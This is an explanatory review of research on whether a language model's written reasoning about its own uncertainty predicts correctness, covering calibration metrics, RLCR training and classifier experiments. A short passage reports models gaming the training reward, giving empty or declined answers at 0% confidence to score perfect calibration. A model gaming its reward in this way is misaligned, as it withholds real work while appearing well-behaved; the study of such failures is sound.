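# Whether a Language Model's Reasoning About Its Own Uncertainty Predicts Correctness, and How to Test It

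## What is a model's uncertainty reasoning, and how is its link to correctness measured?

Uncertainty reasoning is text in which a language model discusses how and why its own answer might be wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers in the same fluent style as right ones, so people who rely on them want a sign of which answers to check. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model. Researchers since 2022 have mostly asked for a number, such as "80% sure". Testing whether the written doubts themselves help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones is a separate and harder problem.

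An invented example shows the pieces involved. Suppose someone asks a model how many days the year 2100 will have, and the output looks like this:

| Part of the output | Text |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | A year that divides by 4 is a leap year. 2100 ÷ 4 = 525, so 2100 is a leap year. |
| Answer | 366 |
| Uncertainty reasoning | The rule about dividing by 4 has an exception for some century years, and I did not check whether 2100 is one of them. If it is, my answer is one day too high. |
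| Stated confidence | 70% |

The answer is wrong. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and 2100 is not, so it will have 365 days.

### What the model writes and what it leaves unwritten

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In this example, it contains no doubt. In the uncertainty reasoning, the model reviews its finished answer and identifies a particular fault, which in this case is the real one. The stated confidence is a single number, and a reader who saw only "70%" would not know what to check.

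The layout in the table follows Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), who in *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained models with RLCR, a method that rewards accurate stated confidence as well as correct answers. Their models write separate marked sections for thinking, answer, analysis and confidence. Other researchers don't give the analysis its own section. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a response as a triple (r, a, c) of trace, answer and confidence, so any doubts must appear in r. This makes it harder to separate doubt about the final answer from doubt about a step. For example, "wait, that can't be right" in the middle of a trace expresses doubt about a step, which the model may well fix before it answers.

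Other signals of uncertainty never reach the page. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the question and y is the answer, which is T tokens long. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers often take the T-th root. A low value can still occur when the model is sure of the answer, because the model splits probability among different wordings of it, such as "366", "366 days" and "three hundred and sixty-six".

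Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, drew ten answers per question and had a second model group them. The version in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them. If all ten answers about the year 2100 were 366, H would be 0. With six answers of 366 and four of 365, it would be about 0.67 (in natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. A weakness of the method is that a model that makes the same mistake every time also has an entropy of zero.

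Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to use the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes text, to predict whether an answer is correct. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models generally do not give.

None of these signals can substitute for another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They also count hedging and refusals to answer as a separate signal, because these are what users read.

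### Calibration, discrimination and the numbers that measure them

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of all the answers to which a model gives 70%, about 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The difference is easiest to see on a small set. Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct:

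| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13 points |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 27 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size. A perfect score is 0. For these answers, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.18.

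The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. A correct answer at 90% confidence contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.44, which gives a Brier score of 0.244.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 24 = 0.69.

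ECE and AUROC can change even when the model's answers stay the same. If the model had given 60% confidence to all ten answers, its ECE would have been zero, because it was right 60% of the time, but its AUROC would have dropped to 0.5, because every pair ties. ECE would also be zero if someone used the marked answers to replace 90%, 80% and 60% with the share actually correct at each level. The last row of the next table describes a different model, which gives 90% every time and is right nine times out of ten.

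| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers as stated | 60% | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.69 |
| The same answers, 60% for each | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| The same answers, relabelled 75%, 67% and 33% | 60% | 0 | 0.208 | 0.69 |
| Another model, 90% for each answer | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |

The 90% model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the one answer in ten that is wrong. It has by far the best Brier score because it makes fewer mistakes, so Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. On the original ten answers, the flat 60% gets a slightly better Brier score than the stated confidences, although only the stated confidences contain any information about which answers are wrong.

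Relabelling removed the calibration error without changing the ranking, though it looks better here than it would in practice because the same ten answers supplied both the correction and the test. Anyone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can fix bad calibration this way. Relabelling can't create discrimination, because answers that all have the same confidence number will still share one number after it is changed.

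A model's probabilities can be badly wrong at face value and still have some use for deciding which problems to try first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it gave at least an even chance of resolving, and assign a probability to each. An audit left 87. The model's probabilities for these averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture 50%. But the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, several of them on linked problems. The model also made its forecasts before attempting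 the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

One weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers come with 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half come with 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time. Treating the halves as separate groups gives an ECE of 0.10, but combining them gives zero because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other. Khaitan and colleagues used five groups and Damani and colleagues used ten, so ECE values from different papers are only loosely comparable.

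Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, since users see the confidence number and take it literally. AUROC matters more for testing whether a text predicts correctness, because a text that separates right answers from wrong ones is informative even if every probability derived from it is ten points too high.

All these measures need a score, so a paragraph expressing doubt must first be converted into one. Either a correctness classifier or a reader model can do this. A correctness classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct. A reader model is a second model that judges the answer from the first model's text without access to its internals. A poor result can then mean that the text held little information about correctness or that the classifier or reader model failed to extract it.

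### Stated confidence, 2022 to 2024 and since

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, reported what they believed was the first demonstration of a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with the model's answer and a confidence label, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, the stated confidence had a mean squared error (Brier score) of 0.220, against 0.374 for the answer's token probability and 0.341 for a constant. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than the constant, and token probability beat both. Each label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications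 were hard for the model. Such labels train the model to recognize difficult types of question but give it little information about which individual answers are wrong.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. They used the probability of the token for "True" as the measure of confidence and called it P(True). This measure is a hybrid because the researcher asks the model a question but reads the reply from token probabilities. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. The same researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer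 correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task.

By 2023 most people were using chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards responses people prefer but tends to worsen the calibration of its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that prompting for a probability often gave better-calibrated confidence than the model's own answer probabilities, which they estimated from repeated samples. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the ECE was 0.256 from repeated samples, 0.234 when the prompt asked for one guess with a probability, and 0.065 when it asked for four guesses with a probability each. Ranking, measured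 by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, barely changed (0.752 with samples, 0.763 with four guesses), so the gain on this dataset was almost entirely in calibration.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 had the highest average AUROC, at 0.627, and GPT-3 was close to chance at 0.513. When prompted to work step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence for every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Like the 90% model in the table above, it had a low ECE (0.064), but its confidence was useless for telling correct answers from errors because it never varied. Differences in measurement may explain some of the apparent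 conflict between these studies. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change whether written confidence or token probability looks better, even for identical answers.

Newer models still have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered test of eleven models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, found that stated confidence averaged 88% while 79% of answers were correct. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band. In the test's clean condition, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 83% were right, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close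 to calibrated. Larger models seem to do better, but newer models don't always. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, had a score of 0.367.

Models' confidence still clusters at high values. Wang and colleagues sampled three small open models on mathematics problems, and for each model fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, although many answers were wrong. Discrimination varies widely with the task. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.942 for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and 0.705 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Developers rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families.

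Nearly all of this work scored the model's numerical confidence. One prompt that Xiong and colleagues tried asked for a short analysis of a proposed answer before the confidence, but they evaluated the resulting confidence and did not test what a reader could learn from the analysis.

### Three questions that need separate tests

Testing whether uncertainty reasoning predicts correctness requires only a reader, the reasoning text and a set of graded answers. The reader uses the text to score how likely each answer is to be correct. If the scores have an AUROC clearly above 0.5, the text predicts correctness. Reasoning like the paragraph about the year 2100 would pass this test, because a reader who learns that the model skipped a relevant exception will give the answer a lower score.

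One test is whether the text adds to what a reader could have known without it. That reader already has the question, the trace and the answer, and perhaps token probabilities or repeated samples as well. A reader who knows the calendar rule would reject 366 at once and gain nothing from the model's doubts, while someone who had never heard of the exception would gain a lot from them. The result therefore depends on the reader. This is the idea behind usable information, which measures how much a text improves the predictions of a reader with limited knowledge and computing power.

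We can also ask whether the text shows what philosophers call privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The leap-year paragraph doesn't, because the exception is in any almanac and anyone can see from the trace that the model skipped the check. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues raised the worry that their own predictor might have learned how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether this particular model knew the answer. Such a predictor can score well without any self-knowledge.

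Showing that the reasoning predicts correctness therefore doesn't settle the other two questions. For example, Podolak and Verma gave GPT-4o-mini only the reasoning traces of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and had it estimate how uncertain the answers were. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's estimates reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The traces predicted correctness, but DeepSeek's stated confidence did so only slightly better than the outside reader's estimates. Podolak and Verma concluded that the model has no directly accessible sense of its own uncertainty. This comparison can't establish that, because the network may hold information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

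## Does a classifier predict correctness better when it reads the uncertainty reasoning?

In the most direct experiment so far, uncertainty reasoning helped small classifiers predict correctness but made little difference to a larger one. The experiment is in Appendix G of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (July 2025, revised version at ICLR 2026), where Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR. The paper mainly aimed to train models to state accurate confidence, and the appendix tests whether the reasoning they write before giving a confidence number contains useful information. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how those models were trained.

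### A reward for accuracy and calibration together

RLVR, the usual way to train reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model loses nothing by stating full confidence in a mistake. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer.

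| Outcome | Reward at 100% confidence | At 50% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression in q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of success, q = p. The expression then equals p², which rises with p, so a model that states its confidence honestly still gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties in their Theorem 1.

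The second property matters because a model can easily get perfect calibration by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR this gets a reward of 0, which is less than p² for any answer with some chance of being right. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone across the whole output, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

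The log score, another measure of calibration, does not avoid this problem. Its penalty is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest confidence gives the best expected score. But subtracting it from the reward for correctness can give an honest attempt a lower expected reward than deliberate nonsense. With natural logarithms, an answer that has a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, while deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence gets 0. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

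The general condition is that the penalty for being right at confidence p, minus the penalty for being wrong at the same confidence, must never exceed the reward for a correct answer. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the log score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw or decline by answering −1 with zero confidence. After training with the log score, it declined almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the log-score model did not collapse and did only slightly worse than the Brier-score model. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni,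 Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) also uses a log score, but it trains the confidence separately from the answer, so the model can't gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

### Training on questions with missing evidence

To give the model something to be uncertain about, Damani and colleagues removed relevant paragraphs from some of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs. Two contain the necessary facts, and eight are on related topics but don't help answer the question. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the training questions, one from another third, and neither from the rest, and gave every question eight paragraphs in total. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 of these questions, and counted an answer as correct only if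 it matched the reference answer exactly.

The prompt told the model to use the analysis section to list specific ways in which it might be wrong and not to suggest fixes. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with both relevant paragraphs missing. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Its analysis pointed out that the paragraphs mention his French and Italian films but never his nationality. The RLVR model simply wrote that he was American. (The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so under exact matching "French" is wrong too.)

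The main test used 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. Six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics, tested whether the training carried over.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
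| RLVR, separate 7B classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage in discrimination there is less clear, because the token probability of the RLVR model's answer ranked answers about as well. Those probabilities were poorly calibrated, but remapping them using some marked answers could have corrected that. On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers better than any of the alternatives, although its average ECE was still large, at 0.21.

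Results varied widely across the datasets in that average. On TriviaQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.73. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, the two metrics favored different models. The RLCR model got 91.3% of the answers right but had an ECE of 0.30, far worse than the RLVR model's 0.09. The RLVR model was confident in nearly every answer, which roughly matched its accuracy because the dataset was easy. But its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the RLCR model.

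Results also depended on the training data and the model. After training on mathematics problems, RLCR was as well calibrated as a separate classifier on similar problems (both had an ECE of 0.10) but ranked answers worse, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the HotpotQA ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58.

### Does the analysis improve the model's own number?

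These gains could come from the reward, from the written analysis, or from both. To separate them, Damani and colleagues instructed the RLCR model to skip the analysis and the RLVR model to write one.

| Model and prompt | HotpotQA: tokens | Brier | ECE | Other datasets: Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
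| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's Brier score on HotpotQA is 0.14 better than the RLVR model's. Writing the analysis improves the score by 0.02 for either model. On the other datasets, it improves the score by 0.05 for each model. The larger gain makes some sense if the RLCR model has learned rules of thumb for HotpotQA that don't carry over to new tasks.

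Even these small gains may overstate what the analysis contributes. The RLCR model had always written an analysis during training, so leaving it out put the model in an unfamiliar format. A model trained from the start to give only an answer and a confidence might do better. Writing the analysis also gives the model more than a hundred extra tokens of computation before it states a confidence, which could help regardless of what the analysis contains.

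The ablation doesn't include AUROC, but a later study reports it for a similar comparison. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without additional training, how uncertain it was about its answers to trivia and search-engine questions. Asking it to reason first raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.66 and lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.34. For models that grade other models' work, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) similarly reports that prompts allowing the model to express uncertainty in its reasoning were among those that gave the best-calibrated confidence.

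Damani and colleagues also examined how much the model's confidence depends on which analysis it happens to write. They kept the question, solution and answer fixed, had the RLCR model write several analyses, and compared the resulting confidences. For most answers, the confidences were close together. They varied considerably more across 16 complete solutions that the model wrote from scratch for the same question. Averaging the confidences from several analyses of one answer improved the Brier score only modestly.

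The confidence number may be this stable because the analyses keep finding the same real weakness, or because it depends mainly on the question and the solution and only a little on the analysis. On HotpotQA, removing the analysis had a small effect, which fits the second explanation rather well. Stability also isn't evidence of accuracy, since a model that reported 90% confidence every time would be perfectly stable.

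Better analyses might have a larger effect. RLCR training on mathematics often produced generic analyses, so Damani and colleagues trained another version. It first learned from 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model prompted to check solutions step by step. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

One of the paper's sample problems is to work out how many different films five friends saw, given each friend's total and the films they watched together. The correct answer is 63. The ordinary RLCR model answered 71 because it failed to subtract some of the overlaps. Its analysis focused on an ambiguity in the wording and didn't mention the mistake, and its confidence was 60%. The version with the extra training answered 76 because it added some shared films back in. Its analysis identified that step as a problem, and its confidence was 30%. This is a single selected example, and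 the DeepSeek analyses probably taught the model to check its work as well as to describe its doubts more precisely.

### The two classifiers in Appendix G

The discussion so far concerns the confidence number that the model itself produces. In Appendix G, Damani and colleagues test whether the uncertainty analysis helps a separate classifier predict correctness. They were responding to evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always influence its answer, which raises the possibility that the uncertainty analysis doesn't influence the confidence either. If the analysis is only decorative, a classifier should predict correctness no better when it reads it.

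They trained two kinds of correctness classifier on the modified HotpotQA data:

| | Baseline classifier | Analysis classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the outputs | RLVR | RLCR |
| What the outputs contain | Trace and answer | Trace, answer and analysis |
| What the researchers removed | Nothing | The number in the confidence section |
| Classifier sizes | 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |

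Each classifier started as a Qwen base model and was trained on outputs known to be correct or incorrect. The RLVR and RLCR models answer about the same number of questions correctly, so Damani and colleagues reasoned that a difference between the classifiers would show that the RLCR outputs contain extra information useful for calibration.

At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the analysis classifier had better Brier and ECE scores than the baseline classifier. At 7 billion, the two performed about equally well. Damani and colleagues suggest that a large enough classifier can infer the information it needs from the solution alone, while a smaller one benefits from reading the uncertainty reasoning.

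The question about Jacques Sernas makes this explanation plausible. The classifiers in the main experiments read the question along with the output, and these presumably do too. To judge the bare claim that Sernas was American, a classifier has to search eight paragraphs about films and notice that none of them gives his nationality, which is hard for a very small model. The RLCR output states in one sentence that his nationality is missing, so the classifier doesn't have to do that search.

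### Why the text can help only a limited reader

Once a model has answered a question, the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues rely on this in their analysis of confidence training, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge it in a footnote. A predictor can still be uncertain, but only because it lacks information or computing power.

In standard information theory, this means that uncertainty reasoning can't add anything. Let x be the question, y the answer, c its correctness and u the uncertainty reasoning. The information that u adds about c is

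I(u; c | x, y) = H(c | x, y) − H(c | x, y, u) = 0 − 0 = 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader. Such a reader knows every relevant fact and can do any calculation, so it has no uncertainty left for the text to remove. Real readers are nothing like this.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapted information theory to readers with limited computing power. In their example, an army intercepts an encrypted message. Under the standard theory, the message contains full information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it is gibberish to anyone else.

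Their definition starts with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes some evidence t and gives a probability for each outcome. The reader's uncertainty about correctness is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve:

H_V(c | t) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(c | t)

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, the limit that the best rules approach.) H_V(c) is the same quantity for a reader with no evidence. The usable information in t is the reduction in uncertainty:

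I_V(t → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | t)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary information. A technical condition lets the reader ignore evidence, so usable information can't be negative. Unlike ordinary information, it can increase through computation. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who couldn't have decrypted it.

For uncertainty reasoning, what matters is how much the text adds once the reader has the question and the answer:

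I_V(u → c | x, y) = H_V(c | x, y) − H_V(c | x, y, u)

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) used a conditional measure of this kind in *REV* to score written explanations by the new information they add. Appendix G is a rough attempt at the same comparison, with classifier size as a stand-in for V.

How useful a text is depends on the reader. Suppose a model claims that 391 is prime and adds, "I did not check 17." The claim is false, because 391 = 17 × 23. A reader who can factor numbers knows this without the note. A reader who can divide but doesn't know which divisors to try learns from the note to try 17. A reader who can't divide learns only that the model left out a check. That is a weak reason for doubt, because the same note could accompany the true claim that 397 is prime.

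In an invented set of 100 such claims, 60 are correct. Fifty of the claims come with a note naming one prime that the model did not check. Of these, 20 are correct, and the other 30 are wrong because the number is divisible by that prime. The remaining 50 claims come with a note saying that the model checked every necessary prime. Of these, 40 are correct, and 10 are wrong because the model divided incorrectly. The table gives each reader's uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

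| Reader | Uncertainty without the note | With the note | Usable information in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't divide | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Can divide by a number named in the note | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Can factor any of the numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Notes are most useful to a reader who can follow up a hint but couldn't have come up with it, so usable information doesn't have to fall steadily as readers get stronger. A classifier much smaller than 0.5 billion parameters might have gained less from the RLCR analyses than the 0.5-billion-parameter one did, and a 7-billion-parameter classifier might gain a good deal on questions harder than HotpotQA. The tie at 7 billion parameters comes from one classifier on one dataset, so it doesn't show that the analyses contain no useful information.

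Training data also limits a classifier. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become more accurate with more examples and less accurate as the set of rules becomes more complex. In practice, a classifier can use only the rules it learns from its training examples, so even one with 7 billion parameters may not find the best rule.

### Other explanations for the small classifiers' gain

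Appendix G changes two things at once, because the analysis classifier reads text that includes an uncertainty analysis and also comes from a different model. RLCR training may have changed how the model writes its solutions, and some of those changes could help a classifier even if the analysis were deleted. The sample outputs suggest that this happened. In the Sernas example, the RLCR model writes in its reasoning trace, before the analysis, that the paragraphs contain no direct information about Sernas's nationality, while the RLVR trace contains no expression of doubt.

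Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out. Two models could each get 45% of the questions right, with one failing almost only when the relevant paragraphs are missing and the other's failures scattered. A classifier will find the first model's mistakes easier to predict, even if neither model writes about uncertainty. A cleaner comparison would give both classifiers the same RLCR outputs, but delete the uncertainty analysis from one classifier's input.

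The analysis can also reveal the model's verdict after the confidence number is removed. The Sernas analysis ends with the statement that "the confidence in this answer is relatively low". In the film problem, the RLCR model's analysis contains the figure 0.6, which would remain after the separate confidence section was removed. That example comes from the model trained on mathematics, though, and Appendix G used HotpotQA. The prompt also encourages subtler clues, because it allows the model to list only a few uncertainties and say that it can't find more if the response seems correct. A short analysis that ends this way is close to a statement of high confidence.

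Evaluations of written explanations have the same problem. *RORA* (2024) points out that an explanation can score very well on usable information just by restating the label that the reader is supposed to predict. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) leaves the length of written critiques out of a correctness predictor because length encodes the critique's verdict. Simple surface features like length can also predict correctness fairly well in ordinary reasoning text.

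Verdict phrases such as "relatively low" could produce the whole pattern in Appendix G. On the modified HotpotQA questions, the RLCR model's own stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19. The 7-billion-parameter classifiers in the main experiments, which read RLVR outputs, reach AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79 and Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.20. A small classifier that learned to turn these phrases back into numbers could therefore come close to the large ones without using any of the reasons in the analysis. The large classifier would gain little from the phrases, because it already predicts correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence does. A verdict in words is still useful to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, but that person could use the stated confidence instead.

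The results in Appendix G are also hard to interpret because they include Brier scores and ECE but not AUROC. Small classifiers can be badly calibrated after training, and text that only made them less overconfident would improve both scores without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study's held-out set of modified questions has 500 examples, and the 95% intervals around Brier scores in its main results on that set are about ±0.02, so small differences may be noise.

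The dataset was also favourable for this test. The researchers had made many of the questions hard to answer by removing evidence, and a model can describe missing evidence in a sentence. An arithmetic slip or a false memory is harder for the model to notice and report. Classifier size may also not explain the results, because the 7-billion-parameter classifier apparently starts from the same base model as the two generators. It may do well because it shares their knowledge, not because it is large.

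Appendix G is good evidence that small classifiers can judge correctness more accurately from RLCR outputs than from RLVR outputs, but much weaker evidence that the reasons given in the uncertainty analysis cause the improvement.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Other groups have since trained models with RLCR, usually as a baseline for their own methods. RLCR also improved calibration in their experiments, but its effects on accuracy and discrimination were less consistent.

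In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The "External classifier" in the table is a separate model they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct.

| Model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: RLVR | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: external classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
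| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.80 | not reported |

The Llama model's accuracy fell by more than seven points, whereas accuracy barely changed in the original study. Theorem 1 describes which outputs earn the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The external classifier ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidence on these benchmarks, as it had on mathematics in the original study. It lost this advantage on other kinds of questions, where its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for RLCR.

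When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a few high confidence values and shifted between them until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. The training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it, so a model that almost never says 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Giving the model practice with the full range of values before RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination. In the original study, Qwen2.5-7B used most of the range on HotpotQA, so the problem isn't universal. But it may help explain why the gains there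 were smaller with Qwen3-8B.

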